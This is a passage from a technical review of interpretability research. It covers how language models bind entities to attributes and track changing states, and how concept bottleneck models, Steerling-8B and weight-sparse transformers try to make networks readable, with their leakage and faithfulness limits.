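Left alone, the model answers *tea* for the receiving text. Its answer after the copying shows what kind of information the activations carried:

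- *Jam* indicates a **positional** mechanism, which looks for the second group.
- *Ale* indicates a **lexical** mechanism, which looks for whatever goes with Ann.
- *Pie* indicates a **reflexive** mechanism, in which a pointer leads directly to the word *pie*.

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because these models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at *Tim* can't contain anything about *tea*, which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name whose vector contains *tea*. It must first determine which name to retrieve and then follow a pointer to that name. Copying such a pointer could look the same as copying the finished answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a further experiment to distinguish the two.

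The positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of a list of twenty groups, but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many other answers came from groups near the right one, so the positional signal is blurred there. Suppose this signal adds 2.0 to the score of group 10 and 1.8 to the scores of groups 9 and 11. Group 10 then leads by only 0.2, but if a lexical match adds another 3.0 to group 10 alone, its lead grows to 3.2.

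A model of the process that combined all three mechanisms predicted next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, testing two of them on all ten tasks and the other seven on two tasks. An observer who read only a group's position might therefore pair entities wrongly in the middle of a list even when the language model answers correctly.

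Researchers have also located some of this information in individual attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information between tokens. A head compares a vector at the current token, called a query, with a vector at each earlier token, called a key, and copies more from the tokens whose keys match better. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compared how queries and keys combine when one chosen property matches and when it doesn't, with other properties held constant. In two models, they found separate small subspaces for a group's order and for its words.

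This lets researchers break down a head's score. If a match scores 7, for example, order might contribute 4 and the name 2, with 1 left unexplained. But researchers have to choose the properties first, and Lee and colleagues warn that a model may not divide its information the same way. In small test networks whose heads had too few dimensions, two properties overlapped and the method no longer recovered them correctly.

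Models also differ greatly in how many entity-attribute pairs they can recall. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, listed tasks assigned to different entities, added distracting text and asked about one entity. Among 11 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway to chance grew roughly as the 0.82 power of parameter count. On that trend, a model ten times as large could handle about 6.6 times as many pairs.

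However, size alone does not reliably predict how many pairs a model can recall. A coarser test on a wider range of models found that recall in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters fell below its halfway point at between three and six pairs. The median for models trained with more recent methods was 16 pairs. These tests measure only answers, so when recall fails, the pair may be missing from the activations, or the model may be unable to retrieve it.

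### A grid of entities and relations

So far each entity has had one attribute, but a text may give several facts about each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts such as one where Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the entities and the relations in order of appearance.

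| | First relation (origin) | Second relation (residence) |
|---|---|---|
| First entity (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second entity (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

Two to five dimensions of the activations at a place name were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. When Dai and colleagues plotted the activations in the two most informative dimensions, the points formed a grid much like the table. They found this in two models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and in five subject areas.

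To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues moved the activations for *Berlin* and other attributes across it and recorded the score of the correct answer. The score was highest when an attribute stayed in its own cell and fell as they moved the attribute away. Disturbing activations within the grid's dimensions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random dimensions had little effect.

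Their questions gave an example instead of naming the relation: Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what? The model can get "second relation" from Perm and "second entity" from Jose, then retrieve the answer from the cell where the two meet. When the researchers shifted the relation number at the example to the next column, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer in the next column rose.

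The grid serves some of the functions that Evans and Collins assign to relationship and position nodes, but its parts mean much less on their own than those nodes do.

| Node in Evans and Collins's scheme | Closest part found in a language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| This fact: Jose lives in Berlin | The cell for the second entity and second relation | The cell exists only while the model processes the text |
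| The relation *lives in* | The column for the second relation | In another text, the same column may stand for *works in* |
| The role of resident | The separate ID vectors for entities and attributes | These vectors don't distinguish residents from owners or employees |

An observer who has only the grid can tell that Perm and Berlin have the same relation to their respective people, and that Austin and Berlin both belong to the second person, but not that the relation is residence. To learn that, the observer must look at the activations for the words "lives in" or at the text itself. In Evans and Collins's network, every case of living somewhere links to one lasting node, so an observer who has identified that node once can recognise the relation in any later fact.

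The numbers follow the order of mention, so a relation's number is hard to separate from its place in the text. Dai and colleagues used several templates and paraphrases to reduce this problem.

### Facts that hold only in a painting

A pairing can also be true in one context and false in another. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used texts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. Other texts contrasted reality with a belief, a dream, the past or a hypothetical situation. A propositional probe that ignored this difference would output both colors for the cup without indicating that only one is real.

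Steele and colleagues found that models keep the colour separate from an index of its context. Changing a subspace of at most four dimensions controlled which colour the model gave. A subspace trained on one type of context, such as beliefs, also worked on others, such as fiction or the past, much better than random subspaces did. This held in three families of models. The contexts came from fixed templates, and the main experiments used only four colours, but the researchers ran controls for word order and word choice.

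The index works like another coordinate of the grid. An observer can use it to tell that two values belong to different contexts, but still has to find out which context is the painting.

### When the facts change

When a text describes a changing situation, a model could update its record of the situation after each sentence. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a record and didn't find one. Their texts describe seven boxes containing objects, then objects being added, removed or moved. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

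The researchers trained probes on the activations at that last word. In CodeLlama-13B, probes that predicted which box, if any, held an object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The researchers also couldn't read the contents of the other boxes from the activations at the sentences that changed them. The model seems to gather the information about a box only when it reaches a question about that box. The probes were linear, so they could have missed a complete record stored in a nonlinear form.

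Tang and colleagues found that the model handles a newly added object much like one in the initial description. It uses mostly different attention heads to bind the two kinds of object to their boxes, but passes on their positions in the same subspaces. The model handles removal more crudely. When the jar is removed from Box 2, the model attaches a tag to *jar* that makes it a less likely answer to any question. The tag could cause errors if, for example, another box also contained a jar. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict new kinds of failure, confirmed them in the model's answers and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

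Swaps lead to a similar conclusion. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used texts that place a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, then swap the contents in a later sentence. Four models from the Gemma and Llama families appeared to leave the original bindings unchanged. When asked about Box R, they redirected the search from R's original ID to S's and retrieved *sock* from where it first appeared.

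In one Gemma model, 38 of 672 attention heads accounted for most of the accuracy on this task. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with average values, accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 when they kept the same number of random heads instead. Copying the attention pattern of one group of these heads from a run with the boxes in a different order raised the score for *rabbit* by 6.79. A similar copy from a text with different objects raised the score for the new object by only 0.26. This group therefore directs the search for the object but doesn't carry the object itself.

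A propositional probe that read the IDs at *R* and *rabbit* would presumably still pair them after the swap, because the model never rewrote the IDs. An observer relying on the probe would then be wrong about what the box contains, even though the probe read the IDs correctly. To get the current contents, the observer would have to read the model while it answers a question about that box, or know how the swap redirects the search. The method might also need changing for each family of models, because the binding information showed clearly in both queries and keys in the Gemma models but mainly in the keys in the Llama models.

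### Why some networks learn to bind this way

These mechanisms could come from the transformer, the design all these models are based on, or from the data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out. In the main task, the network sees an example of a pattern, such as *x y y* or *x y x*, followed by two new items, and must add a third that completes the same pattern. It can solve this by working out whether the third item in the example repeats the first or the second, whatever the items are.

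Li and Webb tested whether a network represented this role separately from the items by replacing one role's average vector with the other's. Their flip rate is the share of answers that switched to the other pattern.

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 different items, two patterns | 0% |
| 100 items, two patterns | 5% |
| 100 items, ten patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more items, two patterns | close to 100% |

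Li and Webb measured these rates when each network first reached 95% accuracy. Networks with 50 or 100 items developed a high flip rate if training continued long enough.

In another set of networks, particular items always had the same role during training, so a network could succeed by memorising which item had which role. Accuracy on new examples of the same kind was still close to perfect, but the flip rate was near zero. Two networks can therefore answer equally well even though an observer can find a separate representation of role in only one of them.

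The network's design mattered much less. Transformers with important features removed had flip rates of about 90% to 100%, and even plain layered networks without attention showed the same signs. In a second task, which required binding entities to attributes, varied data again encouraged binding IDs, and the plain networks also showed a sign of them. These networks were small and learned artificial tasks, but the results make it less likely that binding IDs are peculiar to a few model families.

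### From templates to ordinary text

Large language models learn mainly from ordinary text, so the mechanisms that researchers find with templates probably operate in ordinary text too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that their account of the three mechanisms still held when they spread the groups through much longer open-ended text, although the groups still followed templates. Feng and colleagues also found that different expressions for the same person share an ID, which an observer would need in any text that uses pronouns.

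Reading the pairs from ordinary text is harder. Even in stories about two people, with known lists of possible names, countries, occupations and foods, the propositional probes got all six facts right only 55% of the time. Real documents can mention many people, as well as concepts nobody has trained a probe for, and several of the facts a document states may change by the end.

The propositional probes also do not detect which relation holds between an entity and an attribute. They report WorksAs for every occupation, LivesIn for every country and LikesToEat for every food. This worked in the tests because each type of attribute had only one possible relation. But if a text says that Greg is suing a nurse, a probe that paired the two would report that Greg works as a nurse. The probes also cannot leave an attribute unassigned, so given "Greg and Laura thanked the nurse", they must report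 that either Greg or Laura works as a nurse.

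## Networks trained with named concept nodes

Researchers had to fit a probe for each kind of concept to read facts from a language model after it had developed its own code. Designers can instead choose the concepts first, give each one its own unit, and train the network to use those units. Such a network has concept nodes by design, like Evans and Collins's, but still learns its weights from data.

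### From input to concepts to answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) described the standard version. The first part of the network, *g*, turns an input **x**, such as a knee X-ray, into one number for each named concept, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space". The second part, *f*, uses only those numbers to predict the answer *y*, here the severity of arthritis.

The two parts can learn together, by minimising the average of

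*L*(*f*(*g*(**x**)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*g*ⱼ(**x**), *c*ⱼ).

The first term measures the error in the answer. The sum measures the errors in the concepts, whose true values are *c*ⱼ, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. Training *g* and *f* together on this loss is called joint training. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its outputs. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept values and receives *g*'s outputs only when the trained model is used.

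Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-rays with 10 concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The X-ray errors below are root mean square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No named concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

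Training with named concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. Concepts were also easier to read from the named nodes than from an ordinary network. The named nodes got 3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

A user can also correct a concept by hand. If a doctor notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can overwrite the bone spur node's value and rerun *f*. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the true labels, and correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

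However, one joint model got slightly worse when its concept values were replaced with the true ones. Its λ was 0.01, so training hardly penalised errors in the concepts. Presumably *f* had adapted to the values the nodes produced, even where these differed from the true ones.

### Leakage

Leakage is information that a named node carries beyond the concept in its name. Suppose two species of bird both have red wings, and the *red wing* node outputs 0.91 for the first and 0.99 for the second. A unit in the next layer with weight 100 and threshold 95 receives 91 and 99, so it switches on only for the second species. The *red wing* node's output has then distinguished two species that both have red wings. Rounding both outputs to 1 removes the difference.

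*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

*H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer in bits, *c* is the rounded concept value and *ĉ* is the original one. If the two species are equally common, knowing that the wing is red leaves one bit of uncertainty about which of them it is. The original value removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. An observer who took 0.91 and 0.99 for degrees of confidence would miss it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) warns that leakage rules out reading a node's value as the probability that its concept is present.

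Joint training encourages leakage because extra information in the nodes can reduce the error in the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also happens when the nodes are trained first, on their own. They trained one node to detect handwritten fours and another to detect fives, but used only images of other digits, so the correct value of both nodes was always 0. They then kept this part of the network unchanged and trained a second part to predict from the two nodes whether a digit was odd or even. The second part was right 69% of the time, whereas with the correct node values it could only have guessed and been right half the time.

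The explanation is that a node's value depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between, say, fours and everything else, so images that differ in other ways get different values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a similar account and reports leakage even through empty concepts. Reducing images to a few numbers preserves some of their structure, whatever the numbers are called.

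The problem is worse when a concept has no node. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent properties were present, but only two of the properties had nodes. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random yes case scores higher than a random no case, with ties counting as half. If only those two properties are known, cases with exactly one of them can't be decided. These make up half of the yes cases and half of the no cases, so a quarter of all pairs are ties, and the best possible AUC is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because it passed information about the third property through the nodes for the other two.

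### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to round every node to 0 or 1, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. But ten rounded nodes can sort inputs into up to 1,024 groups. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded nodes for random, meaningless concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

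Designers can also add unnamed nodes, hoping they will capture whatever the named ones leave out. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one for the missing third property, it did not consistently learn that property and sometimes carried information about the other two. Removing correlations between nodes didn't stop leakage either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

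Sequential training is not enough, since the odd-and-even experiment used it. Independent training is stricter because *f* cannot learn from small differences in the nodes' values. How much accuracy it loses depends on how complete the list of concepts is. With all 112 bird concepts, it was about four points less accurate than joint training. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) used only 22 of them, and independent training reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with the same 22 named nodes and 500 unnamed ones reached 73.3%.

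Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is therefore benign. If the named concepts don't determine the answer, an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere. He wants the information about each named concept to stay in a part that a user can correct, so he adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong answers when the named nodes have their true values. With this term, corrections by hand improved even models with many unnamed nodes, including some where corrections had previously had little effect.

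For each species, he also compared the five largest weights in the model with 500 unnamed nodes to the five largest in the independently trained model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as two independently trained models shared (4.5). Without the extra term, an average of 2.0 were the same.

This is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts sensibly, but it doesn't show how much each answer depends on them. If five named nodes have weights of 2 and 500 unnamed nodes have weights of 0.1, the named nodes have the five largest weights, but they can add only 10 to the score, while the unnamed nodes can add up to 50. The difference in accuracy, almost 26 points, suggests that the model's answers depend heavily on the unnamed nodes.

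### Training a network to output its bindings

Naming properties doesn't solve the binding problem, which is how to represent which properties go together. In *Training Neural Networks to Encode Symbols Enables Combinatorial Generalization*, Vankov and Bowers (2019) trained networks to output these pairings as well.

Their code has slots that can each hold any symbol, and a square grid of units, called a binding matrix, for each role in a relation. In "John loves Mary", Mary might be in slot 2, John in slot 3 and *loves* in slot 4. The first matrix shows who loves, so its unit in row 4, column 3 is on. The second shows who is loved, so its unit in row 4, column 2 is on. For "Mary loves John", the active unit in row 4 is in column 2 of the first matrix and column 3 of the second. An active unit serves much the same purpose as a position-instance node in Evans and Collins's scheme. Training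 assigns symbols to slots at random so that the network learns to treat John the same way in every slot.

In one experiment, each picture showed three objects, two of which shared a colour or a shape, and the network was trained to output the position of the odd one out. Green objects appeared in training, but never as the odd one out. The test used only pictures in which the odd one out was green.

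| Output in training | Correct position in the test |
|---|---|
| Position only | 29% |
| Position, and symbols without bindings | 34% |
| Position, and symbols with bindings | 99% |

Chance is 33%, so only the network trained on bindings could apply what it had learned to the new combination. But the middle row is a weak comparison, because without the bindings the symbols were just *top*, *middle* and *bottom* for every picture. In a memory task, training on symbols and bindings raised accuracy on new combinations from 30% to 74%.

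The network produces the symbols alongside its ordinary answer, so they are not a bottleneck. An observer can read them, but correcting a binding by hand or deleting the symbolic output after training would not change the answer. The training evidently improved the hidden layers that both outputs share. That improvement does not show whether the symbols correctly report what produced a particular answer.

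### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) assigned neurons to named concepts in models that classify or generate text, and applied the method to classification datasets of more than 500,000 examples. In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in concept layer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues explain how it works in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

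They first extracted topics from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, including sarcasm and particular kinds of cuisine. A smaller model then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts, one passage at a time. Steerling itself is an ordinary transformer in most respects, although it learns by filling in masked tokens and can produce several tokens at once. Just before the final step, which scores every possible token, the concept layer splits the transformer's state **h** into three parts:

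**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**.

Here **k** is a sum of vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by its node's activation. The second part, **u**, is a similar sum for a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and **ε** is the remainder. The final step is linear, so each token's score is also a sum of three parts.

Madsen and colleagues point out that this breakdown is exact. But it would be equally exact if every name were wrong, because the remainder absorbs any difference. Training ties the names to their concepts by rewarding the named nodes for matching the labels. It also randomly drops parts of the remainder, which discourages the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, training replaces the named nodes' activations with the labels themselves, always at first and less often later.

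Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* overstates the layer's role in saying that it "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The concept layer accounts for 0.876 of the token scores, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder −1, then, ignoring signs, the concepts' share is 7/8, or 0.875, although the named ones supply only 1/8. People can name some of the unnamed concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the model was never trained to learn, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode. Naming them involves the same uncertainties as labelling the features of a dictionary learned after training.

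The concept layer contains about 4% of the model's parameters and comes after almost all of its computation. The named nodes can therefore show which concepts are present when the model chooses a token, but not how the model computed them. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency".

Steerling scores within about 10% of the average of similar open models that used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that it had only a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computation. Their measures of interpretability improved as the models grew.

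For one of those measures, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matches the tokens that its vector makes more likely. Steerling averaged 3.77. The test is informative because training never directly rewarded this match. But it covers only the tokens a node promotes, so a node could score well and still become active in the wrong places.

A forum discussion of the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the objection that training nodes to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The designers can reply that the concept vectors are part of the sum that determines the score. If someone switches off a named concept that contributes 1, and everything else stays fixed, the score falls by exactly 1. This reply depends on keeping the remainder fixed, because if the layer recalculated the remainder, the remainder would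 rise by 1 and the score would stay the same.

Steerling's own method of suppressing a concept avoids this problem by changing the state in earlier layers. It also directly lowers the scores of all tokens that the concept's vector favours. Lowering the scores would make those tokens rarer even if the model had not been using the concept, so successful suppression is only weak evidence that it had.

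### Very few connections

Another approach leaves the concepts unnamed and restricts the connections instead. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Spreading a concept over many units takes many connections, so restricting them favors keeping each concept in one place.

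For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do the task when every other node stayed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary models of similar ability. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely harmed its performance on the task.

The clearest circuit predicts whether a string ends with a single or double quotation mark, and has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which determines the model's prediction. The circuit's main components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of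 their connections serve other purposes.

A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit, because the search for small circuits did not use those inputs.

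In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori trained similar models on short stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit for the sensible version, with "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes.

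Another task used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name worked just as well. Many of the circuits followed this wrong rule and failed when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right on 81% of those sentences. Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. For example, one node detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

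Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. He also switched nodes off completely, and thinks holding them at their averages instead might have given more faithful circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have an explanation, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

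The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train leading models this way. Instead, they have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other type of quotation mark. So far they have tried this on only two simple tasks.

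### From names to conclusions

People who rely on named nodes usually want to conclude that activity in a node named X means X, and that the model isn't using X when that node is off.

Evans and Collins distinguish two kinds of meaning a node can have, based on what activates it and on what it goes on to activate. Training a node to match labels shapes only the first. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term helps with the second, because it requires the rest of the network to give good answers when the node has the concept's true value. When he applied it to 22 units of a network that had no loss for matching concepts, the units still came to track their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81. A designer who uses both label matching and this loss term therefore has good reason to say that a node means at least X, for inputs like those in training.

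The node may still encode more than X. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a *sports* node that also carries information about gender. They note that someone could correctly predict the effect of changing this node without knowing everything it encodes. Correcting concepts by hand and checking the answers might therefore not reveal the extra information.

The second conclusion is harder to defend, partly because it is unclear when a node counts as off. In the odd-and-even experiment, the correct value of both nodes was 0 for every image, but the differences between their actual values were still useful. Steerling's labels raise another difficulty because they apply to whole passages. During training, the model calculates the probability that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage by combining the activations of the concept's node at the masked tokens. If there are 100 such tokens and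 the activation is 0.03 at each, the result is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The model can therefore assign a concept a high probability even though its node looks off at every token.

X may also be present in the unnamed part of the network. Koh and colleagues warned that a model with an extra route from input to answer might also use a concept through that route, so correcting the named node wouldn't fully correct the model. Steerling's training penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, which its designers argue is the right condition because the final step is linear. The penalty helps keep the two parts' contributions to a score separate, but it doesn't keep X out of the unnamed part. For example, if a named quantity is equally often −1, 0 and 1, its square is uncorrelated with it but still shows whether the quantity is 0. An unnamed concept that encoded the square could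 still affect the score.

The model might also use X in earlier layers but no longer represent it in the concept layer. For example, it could detect that a user is a child and use simpler words as a result, so that the node for simple language is active but the node for children is not.

The second conclusion is closest to justified when the network has a strict bottleneck with rounded nodes, independent training and no route that bypasses the named nodes. But other named nodes can still imply X. For example, *scales* and *four legs* together suggest a reptile even when the *reptile* node is off. Accuracy can also suffer. With 22 bird concepts and independent training alone, the model was right less than half the time.

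Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts limits any model, leaky or not, and that a partial explanation of an accurate model is more useful than one of an inaccurate model. This is a good reason to prefer the leaky model for identifying birds, where a user mainly wants to know which familiar features supported the answer. A partial explanation is much less helpful to someone checking that a model did not use a patient's ethnicity, who would also have to search the unnamed nodes and the earlier layers, as in a network with no named nodes.
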